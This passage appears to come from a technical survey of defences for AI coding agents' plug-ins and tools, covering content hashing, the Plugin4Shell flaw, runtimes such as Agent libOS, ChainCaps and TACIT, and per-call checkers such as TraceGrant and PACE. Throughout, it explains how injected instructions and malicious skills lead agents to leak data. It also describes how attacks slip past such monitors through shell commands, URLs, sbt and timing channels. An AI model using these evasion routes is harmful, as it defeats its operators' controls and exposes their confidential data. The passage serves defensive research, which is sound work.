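2. Content hash: the reviewer calculates a hash H(f) from the approved files f. If anyone alters a single character, the hash comes out differently, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to build different files with the same hash. The client calculates the hash of the files f′ that it has downloaded, and installs them only if H(f′) = H(f).
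3. Signature: the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and the client verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the secret key approved these files. It says nothing about whether they are safe.
4. Re-approval: when version 1.5 appears, the client keeps 1.4 until a reviewer has compared the two. If the reviewer accepts the changes, the company records the new hash and the clients update.

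Coding agents often pin a plug-in to a commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot of a code repository and so serves as both a version pin and a content hash. The table shows what each measure can do on each route, assuming the client applies it correctly.

| Route | Version pin | Content hash | Signature | Re-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's update | Stops it, if the registry never replaces a published version | Stops it | No help; the publisher signs the new version too | Stops it, if the reviewer spots the harm |
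| Change of ownership | As above | Stops it | Stops it only if the new owner lacks the old key | As above |
| Remote content | No help | Helps only if the client also has a hash of the remote file | Helps only if a trusted party signs the remote file | No help; nothing prompts a new review |
| Changed service | No help | Can reveal a changed schema or description, but not changed code on the server | No help | Helps only if the change shows in the interface |
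| Self-written tool | No help; there is no earlier version | Can keep a tool fixed once somebody has approved it | Shows where the tool came from at most | Helps if somebody reviews each tool before its first use |

Pins and hashes work best against changes to installed files and offer almost no protection against changes to a service on someone else's machine. A hash can also protect content that a skill downloads, if that content is meant to stay the same. For example, if a skill downloads a fixed template, its author can publish the template's hash, and the client can refuse any other file. A fixed hash would break a skill that fetches current exchange rates, because the rates change every day.

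Checking signatures would have helped against the tampered Claude Code extension if the client had required Anthropic's signature and the attacker did not have Anthropic's key. It would not have helped against the skills.sh clones, because their publishers could have validly signed every version. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends that companies check signatures and provenance (a record of how a package was built and from what source code) wherever a system supports them.

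The main drawback of these measures is delay. A company that freezes an extension also keeps its faults, including those an attacker already knows about. Thoughtworks suggests a short review window before new versions go out, with a faster path for verified urgent security patches. A one-day wait would have kept out the tampered Claude Code extension, which was online for about 11 hours. It would have done little against the skills.sh clones if nobody had noticed the harmful version within a day of its release.

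Re-approval also requires reviewers. Comparing two versions takes less time than reading a whole skill, but a company whose agents use hundreds of extensions may face several updates a day. Reviewers who approve most of them with little scrutiny will probably approve a bad one too.

### Plugin4Shell and the vendors' responses

In September 2026, Air Security published a flaw in four coding agents, which it calls Plugin4Shell. The agents requested the pinned version of a plug-in but did not verify that the code they installed matched the pin. Marketplaces had adopted pinning because attackers were already poisoning plug-ins (Constantin, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026). Air Security had found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed widely; Digital Matters checked them against the vendors' own pages on 27 September (Digital Matters, *Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

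| Client | Vendor's response | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Fixed, though the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 and listed the change publicly | Fixed; Air Security verified this on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its own code-hosting service blocks the attack | No fix reported |
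| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the program and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity | No fix planned, so existing copies remain exposed |

GitHub's reply covers plug-ins whose code is on GitHub. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers object that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, where the same protection may be missing. They seem right that the fix belongs in the client, because only the client has the downloaded files. A marketplace can publish the correct hash but cannot make the client check the files against it.

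According to Digital Matters, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no number in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 mentioned dropped connections and scrolling but not the flaw, so a company reading them to decide whether the update was urgent would not have learned that it fixed the flaw. A company that had frozen Claude Code at an earlier version as a precaution would have kept the flaw that made its plug-in pins unreliable.

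### Tools that an agent writes itself

Some agents write their own tools and skills. An agent that has to convert fifty spreadsheets may write a small program to do it, save it as a tool and use it again next week. No publisher signs such a tool and no registry lists it, and asking a person to read each one would remove much of the benefit. An injected instruction could also lead the agent to write a tool its user would not want.

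*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) proposes leaving the agent free to change its tools and controlling what those tools can reach. Agent libOS is a runtime, a layer of software between the agent and the files, programs and services it uses. Its central principle is that an agent may change what it can request, but this does not change what it is authorised to affect or where its information may go. The agent's tool list only describes tools to the model and does not grant permission.

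When a tool tries to act on a resource, the runtime admits the request r only if six conditions hold together:

admit(r) = live ∧ capability(r) ∧ ceiling(r) ∧ (policy(r) ∨ approval(r)) ∧ budget(r) ∧ primitive(r)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The agent's process must still be active and must hold a capability, a token that grants its holder a specific right over a specific resource, such as reading one folder. The request must fall within the ceiling, which is any limit the operator has set for this task. A fixed policy or a person must approve the request, and there must be enough budget left for calls, data and computing time. The request must also go through one of the runtime's own typed functions, called primitives, which run the checks at the point where they access the resource.

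Meeting one condition does not satisfy another. For example, if the agent has no capability for a folder, clicking "approve" does not create one.

A hypothetical agent is allowed to read a folder of contracts and write summaries to another folder. It then writes itself a tool, `share_contracts`, to read the contracts and post them to an outside website. The runtime lets the agent register the tool, and the model can call it from then on. The tool's code can't access the machine directly and can only send requests to the runtime through a single channel. Its request to read the folder succeeds because the agent already had that right, but its request to contact the website fails because the agent has no capability for it.

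Even if the agent had permission to contact the website, the runtime would separately check the data being sent. The runtime labels information by sensitivity and source, and keeps those labels attached as the information moves through the agent. The operator, not the model, decides which recipients may receive data with which labels. Some sensitive transfers also require a person's approval, which covers sending one exact piece of data to one recipient a single time.

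The same principle covers the other ways an agent can extend itself. Loading a skill does not give the agent the file or network rights that the skill's instructions call for. An agent that starts a helper agent can give it no more rights than it has itself. An agent that returns to an earlier saved state does not regain rights that the operator has since withdrawn.

A self-written tool that can only make permitted calls adds nothing to the effect surface R, because R already covers every sequence of permitted calls. If every effect in R was authorised before the agent wrote the tool (R ⊆ A), that remains true afterwards. If R already included unauthorised effects, Agent libOS does not remove them, and the new tool may make a harmful sequence more likely because the model can now start it with one call.

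### How well Agent libOS has done in tests

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, including attempts to gain access by loading skills, writing tools, starting helper agents and reusing saved states. For comparison, Zhang ran the same scripts on three much simpler arrangements. One passed tool calls straight through, one asked for confirmation in the code around each tool, and one blocked whole categories of tools.

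| Arrangement | Tasks that passed the safety test | Unauthorised effects among those performed | Permitted actions wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation around each tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Blocking by category | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The result is good evidence that the checks worked on these tasks, but weaker evidence that Agent libOS is better than other products, because Zhang deliberately made the alternatives simple and simulated some of their effects. The scripts also fixed each action in advance, so no model was searching for a way around the rules.

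Zhang also removed parts of the runtime one at a time. Without the separation between different agents' stored data, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. When helper agents could inherit rights they should have lost, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised. Removing approval at the primitives produced no unauthorised effects, so these tasks do not show how much that part adds to safety.

A further 42 runs used a real language model, in a single configuration. Twelve of them covered four kinds of longer job, with three runs each: maintaining a code repository, handling a refund in a browser, reconciling research sources and analysing data. Some of the material contained injected instructions. All twelve runs were safe and completed their task, but even if they were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

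Zhang used the other 30 runs to compare two ways of presenting tools to the model, all at once or through skills that it loads when needed. The model completed the task in all 30 runs, but Zhang counted only 13 of 15 as fully correct under each method, because a run also had to follow the expected route and finish properly. These results provide some evidence about convenience but little about security.

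Zhang acknowledges that an injected instruction can still change the agent's plan and lead it to do harm within its permissions. Agent libOS runs as an ordinary Python program, not a full sandbox, and a trusted MCP server on the same machine runs outside the typed functions with the account's own rights. If the operator lets the agent use a general program such as a shell, that program can take actions that the runtime does not detect. Zhang recommends stronger isolation for such components.

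For MCP tools, Agent libOS pins the schema and, just before each call, checks that the server's registered specification still matches the approved one. This detects changes to a tool's interface, but not changes to its behaviour that leave the interface the same.

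## How separately safe tools combine into unsafe actions

Reviews, pins and declarations mostly deal with one extension at a time. An agent can still do harm with unaltered tools whose descriptions are complete and true. For example, `read_file` returns the text of any file in a company's staff folder, and `send_email` sends a given text to a given address. `read_file` changes nothing outside the agent, and `send_email` only passes on text that the model supplies, but an agent with both tools can email the staff's salaries to a stranger.

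Let R(T) be the effect surface of an agent with the set of tools T. R({`read_file`, `send_email`}) includes disclosing a file's contents, an effect that is in neither R({`read_file`}) nor R({`send_email`}). An agent with only `send_email` could send the correct salaries from a spreadsheet by a lucky guess, but that isn't disclosure, because the message doesn't depend on the file. Raising one salary in the spreadsheet would change the message only if the agent could also read the file. A reviewer therefore has to track how information flows between tools as well as which tools the agent calls.

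Separately safe tools can combine into an unsafe action even without an attacker. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for a company's executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry pay figures from the web, summarises the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. The company permits each of the four calls and every tool works correctly, but the agent has emailed out confidential salary data. The paper calls this "permission laundering", because the data ends up somewhere the company never allowed the spreadsheet itself to go.

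### Sources, transformations and destinations

The case is easier to understand as a graph in which information enters at a source, passes through transformations and leaves at a destination, called a sink.

```
SOURCES                            TRANSFORMATION      DESTINATIONS

salary spreadsheet -- read_file --+                +-- user's screen
                                  +-- summarise ---+
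pay figures online -- fetch_url --+                +-- send_email -- distribution list
```

The disclosure occurs when the agent sends data from the spreadsheet to the distribution list. The tool list doesn't show how data will move between tools, because the model decides that as it works.

The path from the web page to `send_email` carries a different danger, because a sentence on the page could make the model change the recipient. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, treats both dangers as problems of information-flow control, a field it dates to Denning's 1976 work. Confidentiality rules restrict where secret data may go, and integrity rules restrict what untrusted data may influence.

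### How review grows with the number of tools

A reviewer could try to examine every combination of tools in advance. They would have to check each order separately, because an agent that reads a file before sending a message can disclose the file's contents in that message, which it couldn't do if it sent the message first. With n different tools, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ordered triples.

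| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |
| 30 | 870 | 24,360 |

Reviewing every ordered triple of tools at five minutes each would take 570 hours for 20 tools and about 2,030 hours, roughly a working year, for 30. Adding a twenty-first tool, even a trivial one, creates 40 more ordered pairs and 1,140 more triples.

Checking tools in pairs can miss a risk that appears only when three are combined. Suppose one tool fetches an encrypted file, another fetches its key and a third sends email. An agent with the first two can decrypt the file but can't send it to anyone. An agent with the email tool and only one of the others can send the encrypted file or the key, but neither reveals the contents on its own. An agent with all three can decrypt the file and email its contents to a stranger.

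*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, may reach it by combining what they have. (Here "capability" means anything a system can do, not a security token.) Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The paper's more useful contribution is a way to calculate what an agent can reach when the rules of combination are known. A program starts with what the agent has, adds whatever any rule yields from it, and repeats this until nothing new appears. In the example, the first round adds the readable text and the second adds the disclosure. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the total size of the rules, so nobody has to list the triples.

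Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. These dependencies are ordinary rather than unsafe, so the figure shows only that a map that links steps only in pairs would misdescribe many tasks. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a company that has a provisional patent on the method. The method also requires someone to write down the rules, which is difficult for a tool whose effects are unclear.

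The raw counts are a poor measure of the reviewer's work. They leave out longer sequences, repeated calls to the same tool and differences in arguments, but include thousands of harmless combinations. If 6 of the 20 tools read confidential data and 4 others can send data out, the reviewer only needs to consider 24 source-destination pairs. A rule that nothing from those six may reach those four also covers every longer chain between them. The reviewer then has to judge 20 tools instead of 6,840 triples, but must judge every tool correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends starting from the possible harms and deriving rules that software can enforce where the agent calls a tool, even if this reduces the agent's autonomy.

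### The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman result

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) took up a similar question. They asked whether a file's owner can tell, before giving someone a right to the file, who else might end up with that right.

Their model is a table in which each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. A cell lists the subject's rights over the object, for example "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a list of simple operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or an object. One command might be "if Sam owns the file, enter 'read' in Joe's cell for it". The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can enter a given right in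 a cell that did not have it before.

No algorithm answers this for every system of commands and every table. The proof builds a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, out of nothing but access rights:

1. Each cell of the machine's memory tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
2. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
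3. For each move of the machine there is a command that deletes the old symbol and enters the new one. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
4. A certain right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even one system of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting table.

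Some restrictions make safety decidable. One is to let each command perform only one simple operation, so that it cannot create an object and assign rights to it in the same step. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest route to a leak then has a limited length, so a program can search all routes up to that limit. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected a faulty assumption in the 1976 analysis of how hard this case is. Safety is also decidable if commands may perform several operations but cannot create anything, though probably only in time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. Forbidding deletion, so that rights can only accumulate, leaves the problem undecidable, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

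Harrison and colleagues admitted that the one-operation case is too restricted for real systems. But O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which a program can decide security in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues also wrote that their theorem should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because it only means they must consider restricted or individual cases.

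### How far the result applies to agents

Agents that accept extensions share several features with the undecidable case. They can create files, tools and helper agents without a fixed limit, and often give them rights in the same step. One right may be needed to obtain another, as when access to a settings file lets an agent connect a new server. The order of steps is not fixed in advance. Agents are in one respect less predictable than the 1976 model, because each new extension may add commands, while the model's set of commands never changes.

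The analogy does not extend to the flow of data, because the theorem concerns the spread of rights. The agent could read the spreadsheet and send email from the beginning, so it can email the salaries without any change to the table of rights. The theorem also concerns prediction over every possible sequence of steps, whereas a program that watches a single run can refuse a step without having predicted it.

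*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves directly that agent safety is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine it in every case. The argument is much like the one for the tool that uploads a file once another program has finished. Limiting an agent to approved tools doesn't remove the problem if one of them is an interpreter, a tool that runs other programs, because the dangerous program can be passed to it as data. Fixed limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but answering it can still take far too long.

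These proofs support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Like Rice's theorem, they don't rule out a filter that blocks every dangerous program along with some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson also count an agent as unsafe as soon as it requests a dangerous program, even if that program then fails, for example because it tries to upload a file from a machine with no network connection. An operator concerned with effects can therefore control the points where data leaves the platform instead of trying to predict what programs will do.

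### ChainCaps: data that can only lose destinations

ChainCaps applies this to MCP tools. It is a proxy, a program that handles every call and result between the agent and its tool servers, so neither the model nor the servers need to change. Every piece of data has a budget, the set of destinations it may still reach. The operator who deploys the agent sets the initial budget for data from each source and writes a manifest for each tool.

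When a tool t turns the inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the proxy calculates the output's budget as

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

The symbol ∩ means the elements that the sets have in common, and Pass(t) is the largest set of destinations that the operator allows any output of tool t to reach. Before a call with an outside effect, the proxy checks that the destination is in the budget of every piece of data that contributed to the call's arguments.

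In the salary case, with invented budgets, Pass(summarise) omits outside email because the operator does not want machine-written summaries to leave the company.

| Data | How the proxy finds the budget | Destinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Operator's setting | {screen, board folder} |
| Pay figures from the web | Operator's setting | {screen, board folder, staff email, outside email} |
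| Summary of the web figures alone | {screen, board folder, staff email} ∩ web budget | {screen, board folder, staff email} |
| Summary of both | {screen, board folder, staff email} ∩ web budget ∩ salary budget | {screen, board folder} |

The agent may show the combined summary to the user or save it for the board. The proxy blocks the email because the staff distribution list is not in the summary's budget. Translating or shortening the summary doesn't change this, because an intersection can remove destinations but never add one. Every allowed call therefore sends data only to destinations permitted for all of its original sources.

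The language model complicates this, because the proxy cannot tell which parts of the model's context influenced its output. ChainCaps therefore keeps one budget for the whole context and narrows it with everything the model reads. Once the agent has read the salaries, it cannot email the caterer a lunch order either, even though the order contains no secret. Starting a new session for each task resets the context, which cut the share of false alarms from 45% to 20% in a set of difficult but harmless scenarios. An operator can also release data with a signed, single-use token that is valid only for one specific request and for data from specific sources.

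### What the ChainCaps tests found

Jiang, Yang and colleagues tested the proxy with five models on 82 tasks, three times each. Fifty-six of the tasks included an attack meant to get restricted data to a forbidden destination or to use it to authorise a forbidden action. The other 26 were ordinary work.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
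|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the ordinary tasks without the proxy, so adding it made two of the models fail about one task in 26. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. It also stopped all 14 attacks by testers who adapted their methods to it.

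The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this kind of failure, so the first column does not estimate how often agents leak data in ordinary offices. ChainFuzzer, a testing tool by Wu and colleagues that Jiang, Yang and colleagues cite, provides better evidence that such flaws are common. It found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications.

ChainCaps also did better than two rival approaches when the researchers replayed recorded attacks. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, it blocked 59.5% of traces, compared with 16.1% for a method based on Fides, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and 10.1% for one that isolates each function. The researchers modelled only the central rule of each rival, so the figures don't show how the complete products would compare. A single scale of secrecy cannot easily express that a summary may go to the board folder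 but not to the staff list. A system with one label for each possible set of destinations would need 2^m labels for m destinations, or 16 for the four above, while a budget needs four yes-or-no entries.

### Capability tracking in Scala

A second approach checks the agent's plan before any of it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short Scala 3 program instead of calling tools one by one. The compiler, which turns the program into runnable code, rejects any program that could misuse protected data.

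Every access to a file, command or network address requires a capability, the kind of token that Agent libOS also uses. In Scala the token is an ordinary value, and a function's type records which capabilities the function can use. A function that uses none is pure, which means it can calculate a result but cannot write a file or send a message.

Confidential files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its `map` operation applies a function to the hidden content and wraps the result again, but accepts only pure functions. Applied to the salary file, the pattern looks like this:

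```scala
val pay = readClassified("salaries.txt")

pay.map(text => text.length)          // accepted: only calculates
pay.map(text => report.write(text))   // rejected: uses the file `report`
```

The agent may write to `report` elsewhere in its program, but the compiler rejects the last line because it would use that permission while the function handles the salaries. The compiler checks the program text once, for all possible contents of the file, and does not need to identify salary data. Types also limit how long a permission lasts. A program can open a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any code that would keep the folder's capability after the block ends.

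The researchers' implementation, TACIT, runs as an MCP server, so existing agents can use it. It treats the cloud-based model that writes the program as untrusted. If the program prints classified text, the user sees the text but the model receives only asterisks. For work that requires reading, such as a summary, the program can pass the text to a second, trusted model on the user's own machine, which returns its answer in the wrapper. The cloud-based model's context never contains the secret, which avoids the problem with the lunch order, but that model has to write its program without access to the document's contents.

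### What the Scala experiments found

Odersky and colleagues tested protection by giving agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 injected attacks and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext, for a total of 131 trials per model and setting.

| Model | Setting | Trials without a leak | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
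|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Secrets in the wrapper | 131 of 131 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 129 of 131 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Secrets in the wrapper | 131 of 131 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 120 of 131 | 88.3% |

Sonnet resisted all the injected attacks even without the wrapper, so the types made little difference to how much it leaked. They mattered more for MiniMax, which revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests when it could read the secrets as plain text. Sonnet's low completion rate in the plain setting may be due to the test's design, since Sonnet often ran out of turns or time, or stopped to warn the user.

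Agents also coped well with the unfamiliar language. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8% of the programs in these tests, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts. On repairing real software, MiniMax's score dropped slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%.

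TACIT compares less favourably than the paper suggests with CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs. Both systems blocked nearly every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated workplaces, and the paper says they completed comparable shares of tasks. But with the model o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four workplaces, including 53% against 81% in the office one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%, but CaMeL was ahead in two of the other workplaces.

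### When a label is wrong

Both systems depend on someone labelling each tool's effects correctly. Suppose the operator lists `fetch_url` only as a source, because it fetches web pages. A web address can also carry data out, and a request for `example.com/?pay=41000` reveals a salary to whoever runs the site. If the manifest declares no outward effect, ChainCaps has no such effect to check. In Scala, the programmer who connects the tool could wrongly mark its code as safe and give it a pure type, and the compiler would then accept it inside `pay.map`. Both systems' guarantees would still be mathematically correct, but they assume that the label is true.

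In the ChainCaps tests, the agent's safety and usefulness both depended on the quality of the manifests. With manifests written by experts, the proxy blocked every attack in one set and completed every ordinary task. With manifests written with a checklist, it blocked 90.9% of the attacks and still completed every ordinary task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% of the attacks and completed half the ordinary tasks. These attack figures are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the set may have been small.

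Third-party descriptions are a weak basis for labels. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, about 2.8% of the described tools had undeclared side effects as their main fault. If such tools were spread at random, an agent with 20 tools would have a 43% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.972²⁰). The real figure is probably lower because faulty tools cluster on the same servers. An operator who reads the code can also write a better label than the tool's author did.

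Operators can handle missing labels more safely than wrong ones. ChainCaps infers from names and descriptions whether an unlabelled tool can send data out. In one test, this method caught every tool that could, but also flagged many that could not. *APPA* (2026) lets data from unlabelled tools pass through intermediate steps and records the missing label so that a later check can take it into account. It still trusts the tool descriptions it has, which it calls contracts. Jiang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server can defeat their proxy by hiding an effect, and that this calls for review, a sandbox or isolation at a lower level.

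### Effects outside the tracked program

Even correct labels cover only what the proxy or the compiler can track. Most attacks that got past ChainCaps used shell commands, scripts the agent wrote for later execution, or injected instructions. If a single-line command reads the salaries, compresses them and sends them to a website, the proxy detects one call to the shell and none of the steps within it.

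Scala's guarantee likewise ends when the program starts an outside command. After that, protection depends on the list of permitted commands, and Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. Their examples of safe commands include `sbt`, a tool for building Scala software, but `sbt` runs code from the project it builds. If the agent can edit the project, it can use `sbt` to run almost anything.

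A pure function can also leak a secret through how long it takes to run. It might finish at once if a secret binary digit is 0 and take two seconds if it is 1, so an agent that measures the delay learns the digit. Repeating this for each digit of a 128-digit binary key would reveal the whole key. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their claims, and so does *ChainCaps*.

A permitted destination may also pass the data on. If the budget for a customer's address includes the invoicing firm's server, ChainCaps lets the address through and cannot control what the firm does with it.

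Some harmful combinations move no confidential data. An agent that may delete old backups and create new ones can delete the only good copy and then find that the disk is too full to create another. The company loses its backup even though both calls are permitted and every label is correct. To prevent this, the operator needs a rule about the order of calls, such as letting the agent delete a backup only after it has tested a newer one.

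## Authorising each action when it is attempted

Rules about data flows and the order of calls apply regardless of what the user has asked for, and they usually allow much more than she has agreed to. A consultant who asks her agent to email one invoice has not agreed to a second email, even if her company's rules allow it. To enforce that limit, a program between the agent and its tools has to check each call against her request when the agent attempts it.

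### Complete mediation and least privilege

Per-call checks are based on two of the eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires.

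Least privilege is easier to apply to a payroll program than to an agent. The payroll program does the same job every month, so an administrator can set its privileges once. An agent may need to send an email in one conversation and only read a report in the next, so whoever sets it up tends to give it enough access for every job it might get. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports that OpenClaw offered 15 tools to an agent that needed only one to summarise a document.

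Complete mediation fails if the agent has even one way to act that avoids the check. If the checker covers only the email tool, the agent can still send a message by running a script in the shell.

### From a request to a decision

A per-call check takes five steps.

1. Derive the authority. Before the agent reads any outside content, the checker turns the user's request into a grant, which lists the effects she has agreed to.
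2. Resolve the target. When the agent proposes a call, the checker works out what its arguments refer to. A name becomes one email address, and a file name becomes one particular file, even if the name is a shortcut to a file elsewhere.
3. Compare the resolved call with the grant.
4. Allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.
5. Record the decision and the result, so that a right to send one email is used up once the email has gone.

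Because the grant comes first, an instruction hidden in a document that the agent reads later cannot add anything to it.

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A language model drafts the grant from the user's request and the tools' schemas. An ordinary program then rejects any draft that is inconsistent or doesn't specify where an important argument may come from. Suppose the consultant writes "email the July invoice to Dana". Dana is the bookkeeper at Marlow Ltd, and the July invoice is number 1043 from the earlier example. The grant could look like this.

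| Part of the grant | Content for this request |
|---|---|
| Effect type | Send an email with an attachment |
| Target class | A person in the consultant's address book |
| Resource scope | One file in her invoices folder |
| Argument constraints | The address must be Dana's entry in the address book; the attachment must be the invoice dated July; no further recipients |
| Call count | One |

Her request contains neither Dana's address nor the file's name, so the agent has to look them up. TraceGrant lets such values fill the gaps that the grant has left for them, provided they come from the source that the grant specifies. It then allows a call with an outside effect only if

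allow = M ∧ O ∧ P ∧ B ∧ ¬H,

where ¬ means "not". M holds if the grant permits the effect, and O if the call belongs to a step that the task still needs and is ready for. P holds if there is proof of origin for every argument that determines whom or what the call affects. B holds if the call count is not yet used up. H holds if the message contains risky material from outside, such as a script or a password, that the user did not ask to send. If H holds, TraceGrant asks the user. If only P fails, it tells the agent which evidence is missing. It refuses everything else.

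| Attempted call | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up "Dana" in the address book | It changes nothing, and there is one match | Allow, and keep the address as evidence |
| Email `invoice-1043.pdf` to an address that the model guessed | Nothing shows that the address is Dana's | Return the call and name the missing evidence |
| Email it to a "new billing address" mentioned in another message | The address does not come from the address book | Return the call; the email does not go out |
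| Email the whole invoices folder to Dana | The attachment exceeds the resource scope | Refuse |
| Email the invoice to Dana, with a password from another message in the text | Risky outside content | Ask the consultant |
| Email the invoice to Dana | Everything matches | Allow once |
| Email it to Dana again | The call count is used up | Refuse |
| Delete the invoice | The grant contains no deletion | Refuse |

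If the address book has two people called Dana, TraceGrant does not let the model choose between them. A selection counts as proof only if a fixed rule picks exactly one entry, so the agent would have to ask the consultant.

Once TraceGrant allows a call, it issues a single-use certificate for that tool with those exact arguments. The program that makes the call accepts nothing else, so the agent cannot get approval for one email and send another. TraceGrant then compares the tool's reported result with the certificate before counting the step as complete.

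A grant does little unless it is enforced when each call is made. Liao and colleagues submitted 82 improper calls directly to the checker, including calls that repeated an action or used an argument from the wrong source. The checker refused all of them with its checks on, but the system let 88.6% through when it kept the same grants and didn't check individual calls.

### Why an earlier review cannot settle the matter

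A registry or company might hope to check a skill thoroughly once and then exempt it from checks on each call. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mail skill to explain when this fails. The skill's code always sends an email, and its written instructions tell the model what to put in the body. A safe version uses a fixed template, while a leaking version tells the model to copy in a password from its context.

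1. The reviewer examines the skill's code and interface, which are identical in the two versions.
2. Any decision based on that evidence must therefore be the same for both.
3. If the reviewer exempts the safe version from later checks, the exemption also covers the leaking one.
4. A reviewer who must never exempt a leaking skill therefore cannot exempt either version.

A reviewer who reads the instructions may spot the difference between the two versions, in which case the argument does not apply. For reviews of text, it holds only if an attacker can reword the instructions so that the reviewer's method gives the same result for both versions. That is plausible, since scanners are much worse at detecting attacks in instructions than attacks in code. Review can still be useful, because the theorem rules out relying on it alone only when the reviewer cannot distinguish the two versions from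 the evidence.

Just before the email goes out, the leaking version has put a password in the body, where a checker can look for it.

When an agent attempts a call, PACE freezes the call's arguments so that the agent cannot change them between the check and the action. It then makes two checks. The path check traces whether secret or untrusted data feeds into a call that could do harm. The effect check compares the call's declared effects with rights that PACE has derived from the user's request, and text written by the model cannot create or widen those rights. To pass the effect check, a call must meet nine conditions, including that the request covers the effect, the rights are still current, and PACE has a working way to stop the call.

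The formal guarantee applies to the strict version of PACE, in which any call the path check blocks stays blocked. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a version that can restore a blocked call if the effect check approves it, so their results are not direct evidence for the guarantee.

### Rights that end with a subtask

Limiting the number of calls works for sending a single email, but an agent that repairs software may need to read and edit the same file many times. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws such access rights when the subtask that needed them ends. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one program file, `src/api.py`, into another, `src/serialization.py`.

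1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the written contract for the task forbids them.
3. It requests access to the second file. The contract makes this file available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing it.
4. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO withdraws the handles.
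5. The agent tries an old handle again, and PORTICO refuses.

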